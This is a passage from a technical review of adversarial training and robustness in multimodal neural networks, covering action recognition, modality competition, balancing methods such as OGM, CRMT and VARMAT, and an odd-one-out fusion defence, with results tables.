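The clearest replication is on a different task. In *Adversarial Robustness in RGB-Skeleton Action Recognition*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to name the action in a short clip from two sources, the colour video and a skeleton, which records how the person's joints move. Each source has its own branch of the network. They used the NTU-RGB+D dataset, which has about 57,000 clips of 60 actions, and iMiGUE, which has about 18,000 clips of 32 kinds of small gesture.

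Two of the doubts about the car detector do not apply here, because the training attack was ten-step PGD and training ran for 80 epochs on NTU-RGB+D and 40 on iMiGUE. The budget was 8/255 for both sources, although pixel values and joint positions are not directly comparable. The table gives accuracy in percent under FGSM and 20-step PGD.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Video attacked, FGSM | Skeleton attacked, FGSM | Video attacked, PGD | Skeleton attacked, PGD |
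|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-RGB+D, ordinary | 88.1 | 49.1 | 64.1 | 2.1 | 11.8 |
| NTU-RGB+D, video attacks | 75.6 | 75.6 | 22.2 | 75.6 | 4.8 |
| NTU-RGB+D, skeleton attacks | 78.4 | 8.4 | 78.4 | 2.1 | 78.3 |
| NTU-RGB+D, joint attacks | 61.4 | 61.4 | 47.0 | 61.4 | 40.4 |
| iMiGUE, ordinary | 62.4 | 6.0 | 48.9 | 0.1 | 7.0 |
| iMiGUE, video attacks | 47.3 | 47.3 | 10.5 | 47.3 | 0.0 |
| iMiGUE, skeleton attacks | 60.2 | 2.8 | 60.1 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
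| iMiGUE, joint attacks | 39.0 | 39.0 | 34.4 | 39.0 | 31.9 |

Adversarial training on one source made the network almost immune to attacks on that source but usually made the other source more vulnerable. On NTU-RGB+D, accuracy under an FGSM attack on the skeleton fell from 64.1% to 22.2% after video training, and accuracy under an FGSM attack on the video fell from 49.1% to 8.4% after skeleton training. Much of this added vulnerability doesn't show up under PGD because the ordinary network's accuracy was already so low. Under a PGD attack on the video, it was 2.1% both before and after skeleton training.

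The networks trained on attacks against one source are much more sensitive to attacks on the other source than the ordinary network is, so lost clean accuracy does not explain their lower accuracy under these attacks. Under the FGSM attack on the skeleton, the ordinary network keeps 73% of its clean accuracy, while the network trained on video attacks keeps only 29%. Under the FGSM attack on the video, the ordinary network keeps 56%, while the network trained on skeleton attacks keeps only 11%.

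### Immunity by ignoring a source

The same-source results look too good. An adversarially trained image classifier normally loses a good part of its accuracy under the attack used in its training, but after adversarial training on video, the action network scored 75.59% both on clean clips and under every attack on the video. A network whose output did not depend on the video would produce the same result.

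Liu and colleagues also trained single-source networks, so this explanation can be checked. On clean iMiGUE clips, the skeleton-only network was 46.9% accurate, and the two-source network was 47.3% accurate after video training. The video-only network was 59.5% accurate, and the two-source network was 60.2% accurate after skeleton training. In both cases, adversarial training on one source left the two-source network about as accurate on clean clips as a network that had only the other source. The NTU-RGB+D comparison is less helpful because Liu and colleagues report 81.46% for both single-source networks, which may be a misprint.

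Attacks on both sources at once also fit this explanation. After video training on NTU-RGB+D, accuracy was 4.75% under PGD on the skeleton alone and 4.74% under PGD on both sources, so attacking the video as well made almost no difference. A more direct test would be to replace the video with one from a different clip and see whether the output changes.

This is the extreme outcome of the linear model, in which all the shared weight moves to the unattacked source. Unlike the sources in that model, real sources also carry complementary information, which the network loses along with the shared information. On iMiGUE, the video evidently contributes a lot and the skeleton only a little, which is why video training lowered clean accuracy by 15 points and skeleton training lowered it by two.

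The jointly trained network also seems to have made little or no use of the video and relied on a robust skeleton branch, since it scored 61.42% on clean NTU-RGB+D clips and 61.41% under PGD on the video. In the linear model, joint training can likewise put all the shared weight on one source. Joint training lowered clean accuracy by 27 points on NTU-RGB+D and 23 on iMiGUE, much more than adversarial training on either source alone.

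A low average loss under attack is weak evidence that a network has learned robust features, because the network may be ignoring one of its sources. Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, point out this shortcut for networks that recognise events from sound and video. On one of their datasets, an undefended network using both sources averaged 23.6% accuracy over attacks on the sound, on the video and on both. An undefended network using only the video averaged 34.5%, because attacks on the sound could not affect it, but its clean accuracy was six points lower. Tian and Xu therefore add clean accuracy to the average when they compare defences, which penalises a network for dropping a useful source.

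More weight on clean data in training seems to keep the network from doing so. Liu and colleagues' own defence adds layers that rescale the features from each source, and a loss term for clean clips. With their default setting on iMiGUE, accuracy was 43.9% both on clean clips and under PGD on the video, so the video still went unused. When they cut the weight of the attacked clips to a tenth, the results changed completely:

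| Weight of attacked clips | Clean | Video attacked | Skeleton attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.9 | 43.9 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| 0.5 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 27.4 | 27.2 |
| 0.1 | 60.3 | 36.2 | 59.2 | 32.0 |

When the clean data has a weight of 0.1, an attack on the video lowers accuracy by 24 points, so the network now depends on the video. It still gets 36% of clips right under that attack, while the ordinary network gets almost none. It is as accurate as the plain jointly trained network when PGD attacks both sources, and 21 points more accurate on clean clips. The weight of the clean data therefore appears to affect both clean accuracy and whether the network keeps using both sources.

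The YOLOv4 detector did not clearly stop using one sensor in this way. Its score on unattacked inputs fell below that of the remaining sensor alone on Waymo but stayed well above it on KITTI, and image attacks continued to damage it. Wang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues thus both found negative transfer, though its cause probably differed between their networks.

### Evidence that some robustness carries over

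Transfer need not be negative. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on attacks on video features only, then tested it under PGD attacks on video, text and sound features together. The task was to judge a speaker's sentiment on the CMU-MOSEI dataset. They repeated the comparison with four single-step training methods.

| Single-step method | Training on video attacks only | Joint training |
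|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 51.9% | 55.8% |
| FGSM-EP | 60.0% | 63.8% |
| FGSM-MEP | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| FGSM-PCO | 65.0% | 61.7% |

The undefended network scored 0.0% under the attack on video, text and sound together. Video training scored within four points of joint training with three of the methods and higher than it with the fourth. If video training had left the network highly vulnerable to attacks on the other sources, as happened in the experiments with skeletons, the combined attack would have succeeded far more often.

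The result does not show how much robustness carried over from video to each of the other sources. Zhang and colleagues chose video because it was the most vulnerable source in the undefended network, so text and sound may have needed less protection. Their network, HighMMT, is also designed to process different sources with partly shared parameters, unlike networks with separate camera and lidar branches. Training that makes the shared parameters less sensitive to altered video features could also make them less sensitive to altered text features.

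The training attack was also only a fiftieth as strong as the test attack, and training lasted ten epochs. Such a weak attack does little to make the network rely less on the video. In the linear model, even a tiny budget moves all the shared weight, but only with enough training. The jointly trained networks also lost no clean accuracy, scoring between 78.7% and 79.3%, compared with 77.9% for the undefended network. Because the perturbations act on encoded features, it is uncertain whether the same transfer would appear if an attacker altered the video itself.

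In the available comparison, training against image attacks made a network slightly less robust to text attacks. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, fine-tuned CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions, on attacked images. Under text attacks, it was about two to five points less accurate than after ordinary fine-tuning.

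## When one source dominates the network

Adversarial training on one source taught the action-recognition networks to ignore that source. Ordinary training can cause a similar imbalance. The network comes to depend mainly on one dominant source and learns little from the others. If an attacker corrupts the dominant source, the clean sources still contain information that could correct the output, but the network has not learned to extract it.

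### Informative, relied on or easy to attack

The dominant source may not be the most informative one or the easiest to attack. Researchers measure how informative a source is by training a network on it alone and testing the network's accuracy. They measure how much a network relies on a source by removing that source at test time and recording the drop in accuracy. They measure how easy a source is to attack by recording the drop when only that source is attacked, within a stated budget.

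The three measures can disagree, as they do on UMPC Food-101, a collection of about 100,000 photographs of dishes with recipe texts. In *Multimodal Negative Learning*, Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025) report 64.6% accuracy for a network that sees only the photographs and 86.5% for one that sees only the texts. Yang and colleagues (2024), whose work on modality preference supplied the late-fusion bound in the linear example, trained a network on both. Its accuracy was 82.2% on clean data, 78.3% without the photograph and 5.0% without the text. The photographs are clearly informative, but the network had hardly learned to use them. Part of the drop to 5.0% may also have occurred because a missing text is an unfamiliar input.

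A PGD attack on the photographs lowered this network's accuracy to 72.8%. Altering the photographs therefore reduced accuracy more than twice as much as removing them, even though the network barely relied on them.

How easy a source is to attack also depends on the network. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) tests large pretrained networks that accept many types of input. At a budget of 8/255, UniBind kept 13.7% accuracy on video, while LanguageBind failed completely on video but kept 16.2% on thermal images. UniBind's accuracy on point clouds was zero even at a quarter of that budget.

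### How one source crowds out the others

In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) prove that ordinary training can leave one source almost unlearned. They analyse a late-fusion network with two branches of one layer each, whose outputs are added. Each class has a characteristic feature in each source. For buses, this might be a shape in the image and a word in the caption. Let $\Gamma_r$ measure how strongly the best-matching neuron in branch $r$ responds to the feature of its source. Early in training it grows roughly as

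$$\Gamma_r^{(t+1)}\approx\Gamma_r^{(t)}+\eta A_r\big(\Gamma_r^{(t)}\big)^{q-1},\qquad q\ge 3,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_r$ reflects the strength of the source's signal. With $q=3$, a branch that responds twice as strongly grows four times as fast. Suppose the signals are equally strong and the random initial values are 0.012 for the image and 0.010 for the caption. By the time the image branch reaches 1, the caption branch has only reached about 0.06. The image branch now classifies most training examples correctly, so the loss and its gradients are small, and the caption branch has little left to learn from.

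This differs from the least-squares example, where the standard solution splits the shared weight evenly. In the competition, a small initial lead keeps growing.

Different sources can dominate for different classes. A source with a stronger signal is more likely to dominate, but Huang and colleagues prove that even a much weaker source has a non-negligible chance, because the initial values are random. The dominant source may therefore be the less informative one.

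Competition also makes the network less accurate on clean data. Suppose the image is uninformative in 1% of examples and the caption in 3%, and the jointly trained network relies on the image in 80% of classes and on the caption in the rest. Its error is then about $0.8\times1\%+0.2\times3\%=1.4\%$, which is higher than the 1% error of a network trained only on images. A network that learned both sources well would fail mainly on the few examples where both are uninformative.

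Attacking the dominant source has a similar effect to supplying an uninformative image, except that the attacker can do it in every example. The clean caption may name the bus, but the caption branch has not learned the word "bus". The reference model from the section on single-source attacks avoids this problem because it trains without the attacked source, so its remaining branches do not compete with that source. It therefore measures how much the clean sources could contribute, which may be much more than they contribute in an ordinary network.

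The proof assumes simplified data, a smoothed activation function and branches that start from random values. Pretrained branches already respond to useful features, so the competition should be milder for them. Huang and colleagues also found the effect in a real network that classified items from images and text. Branches trained jointly produced worse features than branches trained separately, and for some classes the accuracy of the image branch fell to zero.

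In *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning*, Wu, Jastrzebski and colleagues (2022) measure the imbalance in networks whose branches exchange information. They cut the exchange and record the relative change in each branch's accuracy. If one branch loses much more accuracy than the other, the network is using its sources unevenly.

### Slowing down the leading branch

If one source dominates because its branch learns faster, one remedy is to slow that branch down. *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (Peng, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to do this, called on-the-fly gradient modulation (OGM). OGM estimates how well each branch would predict the right class by itself, then scales the branches' gradients according to the difference so that the leading branch learns more slowly.

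*On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also drops the dominant source's features at random during training, which forces the network to predict without them. *Classifier-guided Gradient Modulation for Enhanced Multimodal Learning* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the direction of the gradient as well as its size. Other methods largely avoid the competition by training the branches separately and passing information between them, according to the overview in *Confidence Falls Short* (2026).

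These methods are designed to improve clean accuracy, and their effect on robustness is uneven. Yang and colleagues tested three of them under PGD attacks on both sources at once. Gradient Blending gives each branch its own loss, and PMR rebalances the branches using a prototype of each class. Kinetics-Sounds and VGGSound contain videos with sound, while the sources for UCF101 are a video frame and optical flow. The table gives accuracy in percent.

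| Training | Kinetics-Sounds, clean | Attacked | UCF101, clean | Attacked | VGGSound, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 26.8 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 49.6 | 5.6 |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4 | 34.4 | 78.4 | 20.5 | 52.9 | 17.4 |
| OGM | 65.1 | 27.0 | 74.3 | 37.7 | 49.8 | 6.9 |
| PMR | 68.9 | 33.1 | 74.2 | 29.2 | 50.3 | 5.9 |

On UCF101, all three methods made the network less robust. Gradient Blending raised clean accuracy by four points but halved accuracy under attack, probably because balancing makes the network use a source it had neglected, which gives the attacker a second good target if small perturbations easily change that source's features. Balancing is therefore useful only if the neglected branch learns features that are hard to attack.

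### Modality preference and the margin

In Yang and colleagues' bound for late fusion, overturning a decision takes a change of at least $M/(c_i\tau_i)$ to source $i$, where $M$ is the lead of the right class over its closest rival, $c_i$ the weight of branch $i$ and $\tau_i$ its sensitivity to changes in its input. The lead is itself a sum of contributions from the two sources:

$$M=c_1\zeta_1+c_2\zeta_2+\beta.$$

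The margin $\zeta_i$ is the distance of source $i$'s features from the boundary between the two classes, and $\beta$ is a constant offset. A strong preference for one source is harmful because the neglected source keeps a small margin, which lowers $M$, and the preferred source gets a large weight, which amplifies any change to it. The harm is worse if the preferred source also has a large $\tau$.

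Suppose a network prefers sound to video, with $\tau=3$ for sound, $\tau=1$ for video and $\beta=0$. The sound margin is 1.

| Network | Video margin | Weights (sound, video) | Lead $M$ | Change needed in sound | Change needed in video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers sound | 0.4 | 2, 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.37 | 4.4 |
| Better video branch | 2 | 2, 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| Better video branch, new weights | 2 | 1, 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

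Improving the video branch helps only a little while the last layer still gives more weight to sound. Once the weights also shift towards video, an attacker must change the sound more than three times as much as before. Video becomes easier to attack than before, but is still harder to attack than sound.

Yang and colleagues' training procedure, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), makes these two improvements in turn. In an ordinary last layer, the same parameters determine both the margins and the weights, so improving one can harm the other. CRMT separates them by keeping each source's class vectors at unit length and at right angles to each other, with an adjustable weight for each class and source. It first trains the network with an additional loss,

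$$L_1=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{m}\frac{\sum_{k\ne y}e^{s_k^{(m)}}}{e^{s_y^{(m)}}},$$

where $s_k^{(m)}$ is the score that source $m$ alone gives to class $k$ for example $n$. If the fraction is 0.01 for sound and 2 for video, nearly all of the gradient goes to the video branch. The usual loss on the fused output would already be low in this case, because the confident sound branch makes up for the weak video branch. CRMT then freezes the branches and adjusts only the weights, to raise the average bound.

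The next table gives results on Kinetics-Sounds when one source is under a PGD attack and when one source is missing. The change made by each attack has a Euclidean norm of at most 1.

| Training | Clean | Sound attacked | Sound missing | Video attacked | Video missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.3 | 11.0 | 23.0 | 61.6 | 48.0 |
| Adversarial | 65.6 | 36.9 | 26.2 | 63.2 | 48.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 32.7 | 59.1 | 68.2 | 56.0 |
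| CRMT, adversarial | 76.2 | 46.4 | 62.6 | 69.8 | 54.7 |

The ordinary network relies mainly on sound, although other audio-visual networks rely more on the picture. Removing the video lowers the ordinary network's score by 16 points, but attacking the video lowers it by less than three. In this case, the network depends on the video, but the video is hard to attack.

CRMT teaches the network to use the video. Accuracy without sound rises from 23.0% to 59.1%, while adversarial training raises it only to 26.2%. But when an attacker alters the sound, the CRMT network is only 32.7% accurate, 26 points worse than with no sound. The video branch could give the right answer in many of these cases, but the attacked sound outweighs it. CRMT sets its weights once for each class and source, so the network can't reduce the influence of the sound just in the clips that an attacker has altered.

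Much of CRMT's gain over adversarial training alone comes from better clean accuracy. Under attacks on both sources of Kinetics-Sounds, CRMT with adversarial training scored 60.2%, or 79% of its clean score, while adversarial training alone scored 50.7%, or 77% of its clean score. On UCF101 and VGGSound, adding CRMT to adversarial training improved accuracy under attack by only about half a point. Without adversarial training, CRMT made almost no difference under attack on UCF101, scoring 43.3% compared with 43.1% for ordinary training.

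The bound also assumes separate branches and a linear last layer. Yang and colleagues used only CRMT's first step for a transformer in which sound and video interact earlier. On VGGSound, its accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.7% under attacks on the sound and fell from 43.1% to 42.8% under attacks on the video.

### A vulnerability score from one backward pass

The factor $\tau_i$ is hard to compute for a deep network. VARMAT, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, instead estimates how vulnerable each source is at the current input. For small perturbations of the encoded features $x_m$, the loss is approximately

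$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_m\langle\delta_m,\nabla_{x_m}L\rangle .$$

If $\delta_m$ has length $\epsilon_m$, its term is largest when it points along the gradient, and the loss then rises by $\epsilon_m\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|_F$. With Zhang and colleagues' relative budgets, $\epsilon_m=\lambda\|x_m\|_F$, the increase is

$$\Delta L_m\approx\lambda\,\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|_F\,\|x_m\|_F .$$

The strength $\lambda$ is the same for all sources, so the vulnerability score of a source is its gradient norm times its feature norm. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all sources.

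Suppose the video features have norm 50 and gradient norm 0.2, and the text features have norm 10 and gradient norm 0.5. Their scores are 10 and 5. The loss is more sensitive to a change in the text features than to a change of the same size in the video features, but video is more vulnerable because its budget is five times as large. If the absolute budgets were equal, text would be more vulnerable.

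Zhang and colleagues use the scores to guide an attack, dividing a total budget among the sources and giving larger shares to those with higher scores. On CMU-MOSEI, the sentiment dataset from the previous section, the attack lowered the accuracy of one adversarially trained network from 61.7% to 53.6%.

For training, they add a penalty to the loss under attack:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\beta\sum_m\|\nabla_{x_m}L\|_F .$$

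The penalty uses the gradients at the clean input, so it favours a loss that changes slowly around clean examples. Unlike the score, it leaves out the feature norms. With the norms included, a network could lower the score by shrinking its features towards zero. The budgets in the test would shrink too, making the network seem robust, but those budgets don't limit an attacker who alters the raw video.

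Zhang and colleagues got this kind of misleading result when they used the full score as a penalty. With FGSM-RS, the single-step method with a random start, the network kept 75.8% accuracy under a PGD attack on the features, close to its clean accuracy, but only 7.2% under an attack on the raw inputs.

The gradient penalty can also fall without the network becoming more robust. If an encoder doubles its feature values and the next layer halves its weights, the output stays the same and the penalty halves. But the attack budget doubles, so an attack does as much damage as before. This rescaling can't explain the gains in the tests below, because the test budgets grow with the features, but it could make the penalty less effective.

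### VARMAT's results on three datasets

Zhang and colleagues combined VARMAT with four single-step training methods and tested it on HighMMT, the transformer with partly shared parameters. In UR-FUNNY, the network has to decide whether clips with video, text and audio are humorous. AVMNIST pairs images of digits with audio. The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD attacks on all sources at strength $\lambda=0.5$, without and with the VARMAT penalty.

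| Single-step method | CMU-MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | AVMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.8 → 68.5 | 40.5 → 56.4 | 1.8 → 3.1 |
| FGSM-EP | 63.8 → 68.6 | 49.4 → 57.2 | 0.4 → 11.1 |
| FGSM-MEP | 63.8 → 67.5 | 46.5 → 54.3 | 1.2 → 4.5 |
| FGSM-PCO | 61.7 → 65.6 | 41.2 → 59.6 | 1.2 → 5.7 |

The penalty helped in all twelve comparisons and added little training time. But on UR-FUNNY, which has two equally common classes, a program that always gave the same answer would score 50% under any attack, and the best network scored less than ten points higher. On AVMNIST, the best accuracy under attack was only 11.1%, and the penalty lowered that network's clean accuracy from 67.7% to 62.2%. On CMU-MOSEI, clean accuracy changed by about one point or less.

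On CMU-MOSEI with FGSM-RS, penalising only the most vulnerable source in each epoch gave a worse result (62.6%) than penalising all sources (68.5%). Attacking only the video in training also did worse than attacking all sources with this method (see the previous section). These results fit the concern that a network defended only on its weakest source may remain vulnerable to attacks on the others.

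Dividing the training budget according to the vulnerability scores did worst, at 35.5%. Zhang and colleagues argue that changing budgets disrupt methods that reuse perturbations from earlier epochs. That may explain the drop to 17.5% with FGSM-EP, but they say FGSM-RS doesn't use information from earlier epochs. Concentrated attacks may also have left the other sources with too little training.

The attack strengths are unusual, because the perturbation at $\lambda=0.5$ may be half as large as the features, while training used $\lambda=0.01$. The published algorithm also divides the training strength by the number of sources, which leaves about 0.3% of the feature size for each of three sources. Surprisingly, training on such weak attacks raised accuracy on CMU-MOSEI from 0.0% to between 56% and 64%, even without the penalty.

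The test attack may be partly responsible. It takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it reaches the edge of the budget only if every step points in the same direction. That leaves no steps to correct a bad start. A gradient penalty can also flatten the loss near clean inputs without removing the harmful perturbations further away, and an attack that follows gradients could then miss them. An attack with more steps and several random starts, or one that doesn't use gradients, would help settle this.

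Robustness to attacks on the features also sometimes carries over poorly to attacks on the raw inputs. Under a PGD attack on the raw inputs at strength 0.1, the VARMAT networks kept 9.6% accuracy with FGSM-RS, 50.0% with FGSM-EP, 39.3% with FGSM-MEP and 53.7% with FGSM-PCO. The four had scored within three points of each other under attacks on the features, so the failure with FGSM-RS could not have been predicted from those scores. Zhang and colleagues report no raw-input scores for training without a penalty, so it is unclear whether VARMAT helps against raw-input attacks. The attack could also push inputs outside their natural range, which makes it stronger than a real attack.

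### Balancing under noise and under attack

Researchers have tested most of the newer balancing methods only against random corruption. Gong and colleagues extend Yang and colleagues' bound to networks that average the scores of their branches. To raise the margin of the weaker source, they train its branch to match the stronger source's probabilities for the wrong classes only. For example, an image branch can learn to rule out steak for a photograph of a pale soup without having to match all the predictions made from the recipe text. On CREMA-D, a dataset of acted emotions in sound and video, this raised accuracy on clean data from 68.0% to 73.7%, and accuracy under strong noise from 52.4% to 57.3%. The gains were smaller when the fusion already adapted to each example, because such fusion tends to reduce the weight of the weaker source, which the method improves. Gong and colleagues leave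 adversarial attacks to future work.

In *SAGG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out a weakness of methods like OGM, which apply the same scaling factor to every example in a batch. If the sound is noisy in half the examples, a single factor for the sound branch weakens the clean examples as well as the noisy ones. SAGG instead leaves an example out of the update if the size of any source's features is unusual. With noise in the optical flow of half the UCF101 examples, SAGG scored 76.5%, plain training 71.8% and OGM 59.6%.

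An attacker could probably get past this filter by keeping the feature norms within the normal range. The filter also works only during training, so it does not stop inputs altered at test time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that the average perturbation their network can provably withstand on Kinetics-Sounds is 0.185, compared with 0.073 for plain training. But they estimate the networks' sensitivity from validation examples. The true worst-case sensitivity may be higher, so these figures are not guarantees.

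*Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (2026) questions the goal of equal balance because sources differ in how much information they carry. Its method weights each source by combining an estimate of its information budget with the uncertainty of its prediction for each example. These weights could in principle reduce the influence of an attacked source, but an attacker can also make a network confident in a wrong prediction.

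*Band Together* (2026) uses adversarial training for systems that recommend products from pictures and descriptions. The attacker wants to promote one product to many users, some of whom respond more to the picture and others more to the text. The gradient for the picture mostly reflects one group of users and the gradient for the text the other, so the two perturbations can work against each other. Attacking both sources without coordination would therefore train the system on a weaker attack than is possible, so the method coordinates the two perturbations. Like VARMAT, it perturbs encoded features instead of the pictures and words that a real seller could change.

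## Training the whole network or only its fusion layers

CRMT, the training procedure from Yang and colleagues' work on modality preference, ends with a step that freezes the branches and adjusts only the weight of each source. Adversarial training can also freeze the branches after they have learned from clean data, then compute attacks as usual and update only the layers that combine the sources. A different team, the Yang and colleagues who defined the single-source attack, built a defence this way for networks with three sources. The defence largely preserves clean accuracy, but an attacker can corrupt the features of a single source as easily as before.

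### What frozen branches rule out

In the bound for late fusion, an attacker must change source $i$ by at least $M/(c_i\tau_i)$ to overturn a decision. Training only the fusion layers can change the weight $c_i$ and the lead $M$, but not the branch's sensitivity $\tau_i$. Changing an image by a few intensity levels can greatly alter the features of an ordinary image branch, so the fusion layers have to bring $c_i$ close to zero to be safe. If they did this for every input, the network could not use the source on clean data either, so they need to detect which inputs an attacker has altered.

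Training the whole network can also lower $\tau_i$, so that a source stays useful under attack. Training only the fusion layers can also keep a source partly useful, because these layers can learn to ignore only the most fragile features of its branch. But a branch trained only on clean data may have few robust features.

Freezing also requires late fusion, since an early-fusion network has no separate branches to freeze. Yang, Lin and colleagues, in *Supplementary Materials*, compared early and late fusion on UCF101 by treating two to five frames of a video as separate sources and attacking one of them. With late fusion, accuracy under attack was 46.9% for two frames and 67.0% for five. With early fusion, it was 16.3% and 22.5%, although accuracy without an attack differed by less than six points between the designs. In a late-fusion network, the attack cannot change the features of the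 clean frames. This advantage may not remain after adversarial training of the whole network, because Wang and colleagues' early-fusion car detector was generally more robust than their late-fusion one after such training.

### Finding the odd one out

Yang and colleagues start from a late-fusion network trained on clean data and add two parts. The odd-one-out network takes the features $z_1,\dots,z_k$ of all sources and computes $k+1$ probabilities. For each source $i$, $o_i$ is the probability that an attacker has altered that source, and $o_{k+1}$ is the probability that all sources are clean. The second part is a fusion layer with $k+1$ small networks, or fusion operations. Operation $e_i$ combines the features of every source except source $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ combines all of them. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

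$$z_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}o_i(z)\,e_i(z_{-i})+o_{k+1}(z)\,e_{k+1}(z).$$

If the odd-one-out network is certain that the picture is the altered source, only the operation that leaves out the picture counts.

One training update has five steps:

1. The frozen branches compute the features of a clean batch.
2. For each source in turn, the trainer computes an attack on the full defended network, including the odd-one-out network.
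3. The frozen branch of the attacked source computes the altered features, which the trainer combines with the clean features of the other sources.
4. The trainer computes two losses for the clean batch and for each attacked version. One measures the error on the task, and the other measures whether the odd-one-out network has named the right source.
5. A gradient step on the sum of all losses updates the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers.

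With three sources, the sum has eight terms. The odd-one-out network needs no extra labels, because the trainer knows which source each attack altered. In a detector, the network compares the sources at each location in the image, so it can discount the camera in one corner of the scene and use it elsewhere.

Since the output is a weighted average of the operations' outputs, the odd-one-out network has to identify the attacked input with high confidence. Suppose the output is a single score that should be positive, and the picture is under attack. The operation that leaves out the picture gives 5, and the three others give −40 each. If that operation gets 90% of the weight, the output is $0.9\times5-0.1\times40=0.5$. If it gets 88%, the output is −0.4 and the attack succeeds.

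### Results on cars, kitchen videos and film reviews

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on three tasks with three sources each. They attacked each source with ten-step PGD, except for text, where they replaced one word per sentence. In the task of detecting cars in KITTI street scenes, the sources were the colour image, a depth map from the lidar and a depth map from a pair of cameras, and the attack on each had a budget of 16/256. The table gives average precision for cars at medium difficulty, in percent.

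| Fusion and training | Clean | Colour image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, undefended | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Mean, undefended | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Latent ensemble layer, robust training | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Gating, robust training | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out defence | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
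| Reference model without the attacked source | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The defence scored within about five points of the reference model under every attack. On clean inputs, it scored about three points below the undefended networks. In a separate comparison over three splits of the data, the difference was 1.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.3 points for the undefended network and 2.7 for the defended one. For pedestrians, the defence scored four to eight points below the reference model.

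The undefended networks failed even though two of the three sources were clean. Mean fusion averages the scores from all the branches, so one extreme score can outweigh the others. If two clean branches give +3 and the attacked one gives −20, the mean is about −4.7. A majority vote avoids this because each source counts once, however extreme its score. Yang and colleagues did not test majority voting, but it might have done well on KITTI, where each source alone achieves between 87.0% and 92.9% for cars.

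The kitchen videos come from EPIC-Kitchens, a collection of 39,596 first-person clips. The network names each action by choosing one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. The next table gives the percentage of actions it recognised.

| Fusion and training | Clean | Picture attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation, undefended | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Latent ensemble layer, robust training | 30.5 | 6.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
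| Gating, robust training | 30.6 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 7.0 |
| Odd-one-out defence | 31.4 | 16.8 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Reference model without the attacked source | – | 21.9 | 23.8 | 25.6 |

The gains over the better of the two robust baselines were 8 to 14 points, compared with 28 to 48 for cars. They were smaller mainly because the reference model itself scored lower, and the defence again came within about five points of it. But a network that used only clean motion recognised 19.0% of actions, more than the defended network did when the picture was attacked and both motion and sound were clean.

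The odd-one-out network's mistakes can explain this. It identified the attacked source in 73.4% of attacks on the picture, 88.6% of those on motion and 84.7% of those on sound. If the defended network matched the reference model whenever the attacked source was identified and failed otherwise, it would recognise 16.1%, 21.1% and 21.7% of actions. The measured scores are at most one point higher. The defended network therefore seems to get almost no useful information from an attacked source, as expected with frozen branches. On KITTI, where the sources share much more information, the odd-one-out network was right in at least 93.5% of cases.

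It also failed to classify about a third of the clean kitchen clips as clean. Accuracy on clean clips did not fall, presumably because leaving out one clean source does limited harm and the weighting is gradual.

The defence depends on this detection for cars and kitchen videos, but less so for film reviews. When Yang and colleagues used a random odd-one-out network, kitchen accuracy under attack fell to 0.0% and average precision for cars to between 1% and 18%. On CMU-MOSI, a set of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative, the version with the random network scored 74.5% under attacks on sound, 61.7% on video and 63.0% on text. In the same order, the full defence scored 73.2%, 69.9% and 66.1%, and an undefended network scored 56.9%, 51.2% and 39.5%. Much of the gain on film reviews therefore doesn't depend on finding the attacked source, and probably comes from training the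 fusion operations on attacked inputs.

### How strong the test attacks were

The attacks were adaptive in that Yang and colleagues computed them against the complete defended network. PGD followed the gradient of the task loss through both the fusion layer and the odd-one-out network. However, this gradient may not be much help in avoiding detection. Once $o_i$ is close to 1 for the attacked source, the output depends almost entirely on the operation that leaves out that source. Further changes to the source can then affect the output only through the odd-one-out network, whose probabilities barely change when one of them is already close to 1.

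An attacker could deal with this by rewarding undetected damage directly, for example by maximising

$$L\big(f(x_i+\delta,\;x_{-i};\theta),\,y\big)+\lambda\log o_{k+1},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of appearing clean. Such an attack would look for altered features that mislead the full fusion operation but still agree with the other sources. These features may not exist when the sources share a lot of information, but they are easier to find when the sources are mostly complementary.

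Yang and colleagues also tried other attacks on the kitchen videos. One altered the features directly, after the branch and before fusion, and the defended network recognised between 20.8% and 23.5% of actions, within about two points of the reference model. Another pushed the network towards a particular wrong action, and the defended network recognised between 17.5% and 27.7%. Neither attack includes a separate reward for avoiding detection. There seems to be no published attack designed to break this defence, so the evidence for its robustness comes from the original tests, whose main attack is the one used to train the network.

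### Why two sources are not enough

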